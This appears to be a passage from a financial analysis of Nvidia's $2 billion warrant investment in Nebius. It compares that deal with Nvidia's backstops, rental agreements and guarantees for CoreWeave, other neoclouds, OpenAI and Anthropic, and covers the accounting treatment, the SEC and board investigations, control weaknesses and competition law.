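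Dollar for dollar, equity is riskier for a supplier than a loan. If Nebius went bankrupt, Nvidia would rank behind the lenders, whereas Lucent, which lent to telephone carriers, ranked with their other creditors. Shares can also lose most of their value while the company is still paying all its bills. But Nvidia gets a share of the profits if Nebius does well, which a lender to a telephone carrier usually didn't.

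Nebius resembles the failed carriers more in its debts to others. It too has borrowed billions to build ahead of its revenue, and it needs to raise much more in 2027. Its position is better because customers have signed for much of the capacity in advance, and apart from the Citi loan, most of its debt isn't due until 2030 or later.

GPUs also lose their value sooner than the fiber-optic cable that carriers laid around 2000. The carriers laid far more than anyone needed, and most of it sat unused for years. But cable lasts for decades, and internet companies later bought it cheaply and used it. Nebius's GPUs are already in use, so it is starting from a much better position than the carriers did. But if demand fell for three or four years, most of the chips would be nearly worthless by the time demand recovered.

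## How the deal compares with Nvidia's other investments in its customers

Nvidia's investment in Nebius is one of its simpler deals with a customer. Nvidia made a single payment for a warrant, and neither company has announced that Nvidia owes Nebius more money. In other deals, Nvidia has promised to rent computing capacity that nobody else wants, or to pay a customer's rent if the customer can't. These promises cost little at first, but some could cost Nvidia far more than $2 billion if demand for AI computing fell.

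### CoreWeave's shares and its backstop

Nvidia invested $2 billion in CoreWeave in January 2026. The Next Web called that arrangement "structurally similar" to the Nebius deal, and both came with a target of several gigawatts. But CoreWeave sold Nvidia nearly 23 million ordinary Class A shares, at $87.20 each, instead of a warrant. Nvidia could vote those shares immediately, but it can't vote the shares under its Nebius warrant until it exercises the warrant.

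In early March, Nvidia also announced investments of $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent, which make optical components. Since the amounts are the same, Nvidia probably didn't base its investment in Nebius on how much Nebius needed.

The more important difference between the two neoclouds is an agreement from September 2025. CoreWeave disclosed that, until April 2032, Nvidia must buy any data center capacity CoreWeave can't sell to its own customers. The agreement had an initial value of $6.3 billion, or a little under $1 billion a year. CoreWeave must first deliver the capacity in working order, so it still bears the risk of late construction.

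If CoreWeave can't fill its data centers, Nvidia pays to use chips it has already sold, most likely when its sales of new chips are falling too. Nebius has a similar backstop from Meta. At up to $15 billion, it is more than twice as large as CoreWeave's.

### Renting back its own chips

Nvidia also rents its own chips from neoclouds that have enough other customers. In 2025 it reportedly agreed to spend $1.5 billion renting about 18,000 GPUs from Lambda, a smaller neocloud in which it owned shares. Most of that money was for a four-year lease on 10,000 of the GPUs. The deal gave Lambda a reliable customer whose contract it could show to lenders, and Nvidia's researchers got computing power.

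Nvidia needs a lot of computing for its own research. On 26 July 2026 it had commitments of $29 billion for cloud services to support this research, which includes work on open models such as Nemotron and on software for self-driving cars, according to Nvidia (2026). A lease like Lambda's is therefore not necessarily a disguised subsidy. But when Nvidia chooses to rent from a company that buys its chips, it helps that company pay for them.

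Nvidia went further between late April and July 2026, when it introduced a new type of agreement with some neoclouds. The neoclouds buy Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia commits to renting the capacity, typically for six years. A neocloud can stop supplying Nvidia whenever it finds a customer who will pay more. Nvidia then owes less and may receive a share of the revenue from that customer. By late July, Nvidia had promised $36 billion under these agreements, with payments due to start in the fiscal year that begins around February 2027.

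This is a good deal for the neocloud, which gets a minimum rent for its GPUs and can still profit from higher prices. The earlier hypothetical 100-megawatt site, which costs $4 billion, helps show what Nvidia risks. At the low end of Jensen Huang's range, Nvidia would receive about $2.3 billion of that and make a gross profit of about $1.7 billion.

Suppose Nvidia had promised to rent the unsold part of the site for $12 million a year per megawatt. If a fifth of the site stayed unsold for six years, Nvidia would pay about $1.4 billion, slightly less than its gross profit on the equipment. If the whole site were unsold, Nvidia would pay $1.2 billion a year and use up that profit in about 17 months. It could recover some of the value by using the GPUs itself, but it would have little use for all of them if many neoclouds were in trouble at once.

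### Guaranteeing OpenAI's rent

Nvidia made its largest promise in August 2026, when it guaranteed part of OpenAI's rent and power payments for a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is building the campus, and OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts there for 20 years. If OpenAI defaults in certain ways, Nvidia must pay up to $105 billion in total.

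Nvidia takes on that risk in stages. The campus will open in nine phases, starting in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029 (roughly February 2028 to January 2029), and each part of the guarantee generally takes effect when the lease begins. The maximum then falls over the course of the lease. Nvidia's obligation also ends if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating, because the landlord would no longer need a stronger company's backing.

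In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Equipping 4.25 gigawatts once would bring Nvidia about $149 billion at Huang's figure of $35 billion per gigawatt, or about $98 billion at the lower estimate of $23 billion. OpenAI would probably have to replace the equipment several times over 20 years. Nebius has made no public promise to use only Nvidia's systems.

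If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would have to pay under the guarantee and would lose one of its largest sources of demand, and the $30 billion of OpenAI shares it has bought could become worthless. Another tenant might take over the campus, but one would be hard to find if OpenAI had failed because too few people wanted to pay for AI.

Nvidia has also guaranteed some neoclouds' data center leases. Nvidia says it could owe at most $3.5 billion on these guarantees, and the neoclouds have set aside $712 million to cover part of that. The maximum barely changed between late January, before the Nebius deal, and late July, so Nvidia can't have added a large lease guarantee for Nebius in March unless an older guarantee shrank by the same amount.

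### A stake in Anthropic

Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In the same announcement, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's chips. This is closer than the Nebius deal to what critics mean by circular financing, because the investment came with a commitment to buy computing that uses Nvidia's chips. The link is indirect, though, since Anthropic pays Microsoft and Microsoft buys the chips.

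Nvidia invested in Anthropic partly for a chance to win work from Google and Amazon, whose chips Anthropic relied on heavily. Nvidia seems to have made progress. In November 2026 it announced that it had expanded Anthropic's access to Nvidia systems through cloud providers and was working with Anthropic on future chip designs, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*.

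If demand for AI fell, Nvidia could lose whatever it had paid for its Anthropic shares, but it wouldn't have to cover Anthropic's bills. If Anthropic couldn't pay for its computing, Microsoft would lose that revenue after already buying the chips from Nvidia.

### Where Nebius stands

The table compares the deals. The last column covers only the losses from the arrangement itself, because a fall in demand would also reduce Nvidia's future chip sales in every case.

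| Deal | Sum | What Nvidia gets | Purchase promise or backstop | Who loses if demand falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, March 2026 | $2bn | Prefunded warrant | None reported | Nvidia, up to the $2bn it paid |
| CoreWeave, January 2026 | $2bn | Class A shares | None reported for the share purchase | Nvidia, up to the $2bn it paid |
| CoreWeave, September 2025 | $6.3bn initially | Use of the capacity it buys | Nvidia buys unsold capacity until April 2032 | Nvidia, which pays for capacity it may not need |
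| Lambda, 2025 | $1.5bn | Use of about 18,000 GPUs | Nvidia rents the GPUs | Nvidia, if it no longer needs them |
| Unnamed neoclouds, 2026 | $36bn | Use of capacity, possibly a share of revenue | Neoclouds buy Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia rents what they don't sell | Nvidia, which pays the minimum rent |
| OpenAI's Ohio leases, August 2026 | Up to $105bn | A site almost exclusively for its systems | Nvidia covers part of the rent and power bills | Nvidia, if OpenAI defaults |
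| Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to $10bn | Shares | Anthropic buys $30bn of computing from Microsoft | Nvidia as a shareholder, and Microsoft if Anthropic can't pay |

Nvidia bought equity in Nebius, with no reported backstop. The most Nvidia can lose on the investment is the $2 billion it has already paid, and Nebius can't ask Nvidia for more money if Nebius's customers leave.

That could have changed since March. Nvidia started signing the $36 billion of rental agreements after it invested in Nebius, and it hasn't named the neoclouds involved. Neither company has announced that Nebius is one of them. If it were, the argument that Nebius's demand comes from outside customers would be weaker, because Nvidia would be supporting both Nebius's chip purchases and the rent those chips earned.

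### The size of the portfolio

Nvidia held $99 billion of equity investments on 26 July 2026. Its balance sheet shows $42.8 billion of listed holdings, and its notes show $47.9 billion of stakes in private companies. The remaining $8 billion or so consisted of investments in firms that finance data centers and other infrastructure, and listed shares that Nvidia had agreed to keep for longer, until December 2027.

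Nvidia's listed holdings include a combined $10.8 billion of unregistered warrants, like the one from Nebius, and preferred stock convertible into listed shares. At Nebius's August share price, the Nebius warrant alone would make up more than 40% of that total.

The portfolio has grown fast. In late January, the same categories of investment came to about $40 billion. By 26 April, the main listed holdings had risen from $12.9 billion to $30.2 billion, and the private ones, including the financing firms, from $22.3 billion to $43.4 billion, according to Nvidia. Over the six months to late July, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on new stakes, slightly more than the $39 billion it spent buying back its own shares. It also sold $7.2 billion of stakes and gained $23.7 billion on its investments.

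Nebius received about 5% of what Nvidia spent on stakes in those six months. The six-month lock-up wasn't unusual either, since $36.9 billion of Nvidia's listed holdings were under short-term selling restrictions in July.

Nvidia reported eight listed positions on its Form 13F for 30 September, including CoreWeave. The form leaves out the Nebius warrant and stakes in private companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some private stakes later move onto the list. Between late April and late July, Nvidia reclassified $12.3 billion of private holdings, mainly because the shares had started trading publicly. Its stake in the AI developer xAI became SpaceX shares when SpaceX bought xAI.

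Nvidia's largest commitments to its customers are guarantees, rental agreements and data center leases. The guarantees for OpenAI and the neoclouds come to $108.5 billion. The rental agreements add $36 billion, and the leases, which Nvidia expects to hand over to other companies, add $20 billion. The total is $164.5 billion, about two thirds more than the value of Nvidia's equity investments.

Nvidia will never pay most of the $164.5 billion in commitments if its customers stay healthy, and the commitments run for up to 20 years. It could also afford large losses. Its net profit was $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended in October, and at that rate it would earn $164.5 billion in about seven and a half months. But Nvidia would be most likely to have to pay when its profits were falling, so this comparison understates the risk.

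### What Nvidia says it wants

Nvidia wrote that it makes investments and commitments to improve its growth opportunities, develop the network of companies around its products and strengthen its competitive position. Almost any company could give these reasons for its investments, but Nvidia's explanation of what holds back its customers is more informative.

Nvidia thinks shortages of land, power, buildings and capital could limit its revenue. It expects large cloud companies and other businesses with good credit ratings to find their own sites, so it is concentrating its help on neoclouds and AI developers. It compares securing data center sites to ordering parts from suppliers, because in both cases it commits money early to something scarce when it can see that customers will want it.

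The comparison makes some sense. As of July, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $279 billion, up from $119 billion a quarter earlier, and the parts it is buying would be worth much less if its customers had nowhere to install the finished chips. But Nvidia can use a memory chip in a system for any customer, while its guarantee on a campus in Ohio depends on OpenAI. Nvidia can also cancel or reschedule some supply orders before they become firm, and it has less flexibility with a 20-year guarantee.

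Nvidia is also trying to get others to provide more of the money. In August it signed preliminary agreements with several large capital providers, aimed at raising more than $500 billion over time for AI infrastructure. The providers would decide which projects to fund. For some projects, Nvidia might promise "limited residual-value support", meaning it would cover part of the loss if the equipment turned out to be worth less than expected.

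That promise would shift some of the risk of chips becoming obsolete to Nvidia, which does most to make them obsolete. A successful new GPU would then also cost Nvidia money, because it would lower the value of older GPUs that Nvidia had partly guaranteed. Given how much Nebius has to raise for 2027, this kind of funding could be more useful to it than another $2 billion from Nvidia.

### Owning parts of two competitors

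Nebius and CoreWeave rent similar computing capacity to many of the same kinds of customers, and Meta and Microsoft have used both. When they compete for a contract, Nvidia sells the GPUs whichever company wins. Nvidia also owns shares in both, so it doesn't have to guess which will do better.

But Nvidia's interests differ from those of Nebius's other shareholders. In the best case, the hypothetical 100-megawatt site would earn its owner $2.1 billion before interest over five years. If Nebius owned the site, Nvidia's roughly 8% stake would entitle it to about $170 million of that. Nvidia's gross profit from supplying the site would be about ten times as much. Nvidia therefore has a much stronger reason to want neoclouds to buy many GPUs than to earn high profits from each one.

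If both companies built too much, rents would fall and their shareholders would suffer, but Nvidia would already have been paid for the chips. So Nvidia isn't a neutral judge of whether a neocloud like Nebius should build 5 gigawatts, although its engineers may give excellent advice on how to do it.

Nvidia's investments seem unlikely to weaken competition among neoclouds. Economists sometimes worry that competing companies with the same shareholder will compete less hard, since the shareholder gains little when one takes business from another. But Nvidia would have less than 4% of the votes at Nebius even after exercising its warrant, and low rental prices usually help Nvidia by encouraging people to use more computing. A more realistic worry is that Nvidia could favor one neocloud when its chips are scarce. As their supplier, Nvidia also knows a good deal about what each neocloud has ordered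 and when that neocloud hopes to open new sites.

There is no public sign that Nvidia has favored either Nebius or CoreWeave, and both were among the first to get its Vera Rubin systems. So were Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which can pay for their chips without an investment from Nvidia, so companies don't seem to need one to get its newest systems early. But Nvidia's November announcement, as carried by TechPowerUp, didn't include the number of systems each customer had received, so CoreWeave could have received many more than Nebius.

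A glut of GPUs would give Nvidia more reason to favor CoreWeave over Nebius, because it has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity. Suppose a customer planning to spend $100 million a year could choose either company, and CoreWeave had empty data centers that Nvidia was obliged to pay for. If the customer chose CoreWeave, Nvidia could save up to $100 million a year, and through its stake in Nebius it would lose only about 8% of the profit Nebius would have made on the contract.

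## How Nvidia accounts for such stakes and what regulators are examining

Nvidia records its chip sales to Nebius and its stake in Nebius separately. A chip sale counts as revenue once the customer takes control of the equipment. The warrant Nvidia bought for $2 billion in cash is an asset worth about that much, so the purchase wasn't an expense.

If Nebius spends some of that cash on Nvidia's equipment, Nvidia reports the sale as revenue but doesn't record the investment as an expense. If Nebius spent $1.2 billion of the cash this way and the warrant then rose in value by $1 billion, the effects at Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% would be as follows.

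| Event | Change in Nvidia's cash | Revenue | Profit before overheads and tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys the warrant | –$2.0bn | None | None |
| Nvidia makes and sells the equipment | +$0.9bn | $1.2bn | +$0.9bn |
| The warrant gains value | None | None | +$1.0bn |

Nvidia would report $1.9 billion of profit while holding $1.1 billion less cash. The profit is real in that Nvidia owns a warrant worth $3 billion, but a fall in Nebius's share price could erase $1 billion of that profit.

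### How Nebius's share price moves Nvidia's profit

US companies generally carry their stakes in listed companies at fair value, which for ordinary shares is the market price at the end of the quarter. Any change since the previous quarter goes into profit, even if the company has sold nothing. Nvidia would pay almost nothing to exercise its Nebius warrant, so the warrant's fair value should stay close to that of the shares. Each $10 change in Nebius's share price therefore changes Nvidia's pre-tax profit by about $211 million, or $223 million including the shares Nvidia bought in 2024.

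The table uses real share prices but pretends that an accounting quarter ended on each date.

| Share price at the end of the quarter | Value of the warrant | Gain or loss that quarter | Total since March |
|---|---|---|---|
| $286.69, June's highest close | $6.04bn | +$4.04bn | +$4.04bn |
| $158.89, in October | $3.35bn | –$2.69bn | +$1.35bn |
| $113.47, on 3 December | $2.39bn | –$0.96bn | +$0.39bn |

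Nvidia would have reported a gain of $4 billion and then losses of almost $3.7 billion without buying or selling anything. After tax at the 21% federal rate, the $4 billion gain would equal only about 5% of its net profit for the quarter that ended in July.

The whole portfolio has a much larger effect. The next table uses figures from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. The last row shows Nvidia's alternative measure of profit, which leaves out investment gains and a few other items.

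| | Quarter to April 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $81.6bn | $96.2bn | +18% |
| Operating profit | $53.5bn | $63.7bn | +19% |
| Net profit | $58.3bn | $59.7bn | +2% |
| Alternative net profit | $45.5bn | $54.0bn | +19% |

Net profit is normally lower than operating profit because it is calculated after tax. Nvidia's was higher in the April quarter because the company had so much income from outside its operations. Its two measures of net profit differed by $12.8 billion that quarter, or 22% of the official figure, and by $5.7 billion the next quarter. Together, these differences are about what would remain of Nvidia's $23.7 billion of investment gains after tax.

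Investment gains can therefore hide growth as well as exaggerate it. Nvidia's net profit barely grew between the two quarters, while its operating profit rose by 19%. Operating profit is the better guide to the chip business's performance, though it still includes the profit on chips that customers bought with Nvidia's money.

Stakes in private companies such as OpenAI are harder to value than the Nebius warrant, which outsiders can value on any trading day by multiplying the number of shares it covers by Nebius's share price. US accounting rules let a company record private stakes at cost until a similar share sells at a different price or the stake loses value. The recorded value can therefore stay the same for months and then jump after a funding round.

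### The rule on payments to customers

Under US revenue rules, a supplier that gives money to a customer must deduct it from revenue, unless it gets something separate and valuable in return. If the supplier pays more than that is worth, it must deduct the excess.

If a chipmaker sells a customer $100 million of chips and pays back $10 million for nothing in return, its revenue is $90 million. If the $10 million instead buys advertising worth $6 million, only the $4 million overpayment is deducted, and revenue is $96 million.

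Nvidia paid $94.94 a share for its Nebius stake when the market price was about $96.40, so it received shares worth about $2.03 billion for its $2 billion. Because it didn't overpay, it should have nothing to deduct from its revenue under this rule. This is an inference from the deal's public terms, not a report of how Nvidia recorded the deal in its books.

The result would change if Nvidia had paid well above the market price. If it had paid $120 a share, its $2 billion would have bought 16.7 million shares worth about $1.6 billion. The other $400 million or so would have been a disguised discount on chips, and Nvidia would have had to reduce its revenue by that amount as it sold the chips.

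The fair value of the warrant is slightly debatable because Nvidia couldn't resell it freely. Accountants generally ignore a contractual lock-up when they value shares, but they may lower the value to reflect legal limits on selling unregistered shares. If those limits made the warrant worth 5% less than ordinary shares, Nvidia would have overpaid by about $71 million, which is less than 0.5% of what Nebius probably spends on Nvidia's equipment in 2026.

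The rule also covers payments to companies that buy the supplier's products from its direct customers, such as a cloud company that gets its GPUs inside another manufacturer's servers, so Nvidia couldn't avoid the rule by selling through a middleman.

But the rule doesn't address the main complaint about circular financing, because it depends on whether the supplier got fair value for its money, not on how the customer spends it. Nebius could spend every dollar of a fairly priced investment on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia could still record all of those sales as revenue.

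A separate rule bars companies from recording revenue on contracts that lack commercial substance, which means they don't change the company's expected future cash flows. The rule applies to companies that simply pass money and goods back and forth. It would be hard to apply to Nebius, which pays for most of its chips with money from customers and lenders.

### What Nvidia discloses about sales to companies it part-owns

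US companies must disclose how much revenue they get from any customer that accounts for at least 10% of their total, though they don't have to name the customer. Nebius probably provides about 4–5% of Nvidia's revenue, so this requirement doesn't apply to it.

If Nvidia and Nebius were related parties, Nvidia would also have to disclose any material sales to Nebius. An investor with significant influence over a company is usually a related party, and accountants normally presume such influence at 20% of the votes. Nvidia would have only 3.9% even after exercising its warrant, and it has announced no board seat. Accountants also consider whether a company depends on the investor's technology and trades heavily with it, and Nebius does both. These facts strengthen the case that Nvidia has significant influence, but they probably aren't enough on their own to establish it.

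If Nvidia had significant influence, it might also have to record its share of Nebius's profits and losses instead of changes in the share price. That would make Nvidia's profit steadier. For example, its share of Nebius's third-quarter net loss would have been only about $3 million.

Nvidia divides its data center revenue into hyperscalers and everyone else, which is little help in testing the charge of circular financing because it doesn't separate out the companies Nvidia has invested in. A single figure for sales to all those companies would be much more useful.

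The geographic figures can also mislead because Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where a customer has its headquarters. Revenue from chips it sells directly to Nebius for use in New Jersey would presumably count as Dutch. If a Taiwanese manufacturer bought the chips and built the servers, the revenue might count as Taiwanese.

### The SEC's accounting inquiry

Coverage of an SEC inquiry into Nvidia has mentioned how the company reports revenue by country. The Wall Street Journal revealed the civil investigation on 17 November 2026 and reported that one question is whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors. Three days later, Reuters reported that enforcement staff were looking at potential accounting issues (Dina, 2026, *SEC examines Nvidia’s accounting as its stock suffers worst run since 2008*). A source told The New York Times that the inquiry was at an early stage and might not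 lead to charges.

Neither Reuters nor The New York Times could identify the accounting issues. Both pointed to Nvidia's switch in 2025 from reporting revenue by customers' billing addresses to reporting it by their headquarters, after which Singapore disappeared from the breakdown. Neither method shows where the chips end up. AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) explains that the change matters because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities have investigated over suspected shipments of restricted AI chips to China.

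None of this reporting connects the inquiry to Nebius or to Nvidia's stakes in its customers. That is only weak evidence that the SEC isn't interested in them, since the reporters didn't know what the staff were examining. Many SEC investigations close without action.

The Justice Department has separately subpoenaed Nvidia in an investigation of chip smuggling to China, according to a Yahoo Finance report cited in MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026).

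### The board's investigation and Huang's return

Nvidia's board opened its own investigation on 8 November, after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Jensen Huang. A committee of independent directors oversees the investigation. On 10 November, the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz to carry it out.

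The investigation has since grown. According to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026), the board is examining whether Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive broke US law or company policy, and whether he broke policies on relationships with employees. It is also examining a relationship between Ajay Puri, a former executive vice president, and a former sales leader at the server maker Super Micro Computer. *Nvidia misses 10-Q deadline after finding ‘material weaknesses’ in controls* (Dina, 2026) adds that the investigators are checking for breaches of export controls. Nebius doesn't appear in these descriptions.

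Huang resigned on 12 November, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026). The chair then said that the board "does not intend" to bring him back, according to Nolan's *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). But on 23 November Nvidia announced that the board had unanimously reinstated him as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, had filled in as chief executive.

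Huang's return makes Nvidia less likely to suddenly change its policy of investing in customers. But the board's investigation continues. Nvidia has also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security, and is looking for a chief compliance officer.

### The weaknesses in Nvidia's controls

On 4 December Nvidia told the SEC that it had found "material weaknesses" in its internal control over financial reporting, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch mistakes in its accounts. A weakness is material if it leaves a reasonable possibility that a significant error will get through, even if none has.

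Nvidia described two main failures, quoted in Bomey's *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"* (2026). Senior managers hadn't reported relationships that company policy required them to report, and so had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top". Nvidia also hadn't passed earlier reports about a former executive to the right people, and its policy didn't specify when staff had to do so. Some of those reports came through an internal hotline, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026).

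Private relationships matter to accountants because an executive could favor a company connected to a partner or relative, for example by offering it better prices or scarce chips. Nvidia can look for such deals, and disclose them where necessary, only if it knows about the connection.

Nvidia has withdrawn its conclusion that its controls were effective on 25 January 2026, and its auditor PwC's opinion on those controls no longer stands. The withdrawal also covers Nvidia's next two quarterly reports, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* in the pseudonymous newsletter Second Order by TKN (2026). Nvidia bought the Nebius warrant during the first of those quarters, so the withdrawal covers the first reports to include it.

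That gives little reason to doubt the reported value of the warrant, because both companies have published the number of shares and the market sets their price. Investors have to rely much more on Nvidia's controls for things they can't check, such as side agreements with customers.

Nvidia found that the weaknesses had not caused errors in its past financial statements. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told MarketWatch that this "appears to remove the bigger risk". The finding could still change. Nvidia is checking whether some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules and whether the shipments affect its accounts. It is also reviewing its disclosures after that week's congressional hearings.

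### The late quarterly report

Nvidia announced its results for the October quarter on 17 November but missed the 4 December deadline for its full quarterly report, the 10-Q. The SEC allows five extra calendar days, until 9 December, and Nvidia intends to file by then. Second Order by TKN reported on 7 December that Nvidia had not yet filed.

Nvidia has already announced its revenue and profit, but the missing report should give more detail on its investments, guarantees and agreements to rent capacity from neoclouds. The latest full figures for these date from July. Investors could use the report to see how much Nvidia's support for its customers grew over the summer, though it may not name the neoclouds involved.

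Nvidia also missed this kind of deadline in 2006, when a review of old stock-option grants delayed a quarterly report by several weeks and put the company at risk of losing its Nasdaq listing, according to MarketWatch. That review led Nvidia to correct three years of accounts. The 2026 delay would look much more serious if it also led to a correction, or if Nvidia missed the extended deadline.

### How competition law could apply

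Competition authorities could examine Nvidia's stake in Nebius, and Nvidia may have to notify those in the US before it exercises the warrant. The exemption for foreign companies probably wouldn't apply, since it is meant for companies with little US business and Nebius is building large data centers there.

Nvidia would have a better chance with the exemption for passive stakes of up to 10%. But investors generally can't use it to buy into a competitor, and Nvidia has sold cloud computing under its own DGX Cloud brand. US merger filings are confidential, so Nvidia could file and receive clearance without the public finding out.

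Authorities can also investigate small stakes that need no notification. They would probably examine whether Nvidia supplies scarce chips first to the neoclouds it part-owns, or uses its investments to keep them from buying rival chips. The public terms of the Nebius deal offer little support for such a case, because they don't require Nebius to buy only from Nvidia. Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus is a more obvious target, since the campus must use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively.
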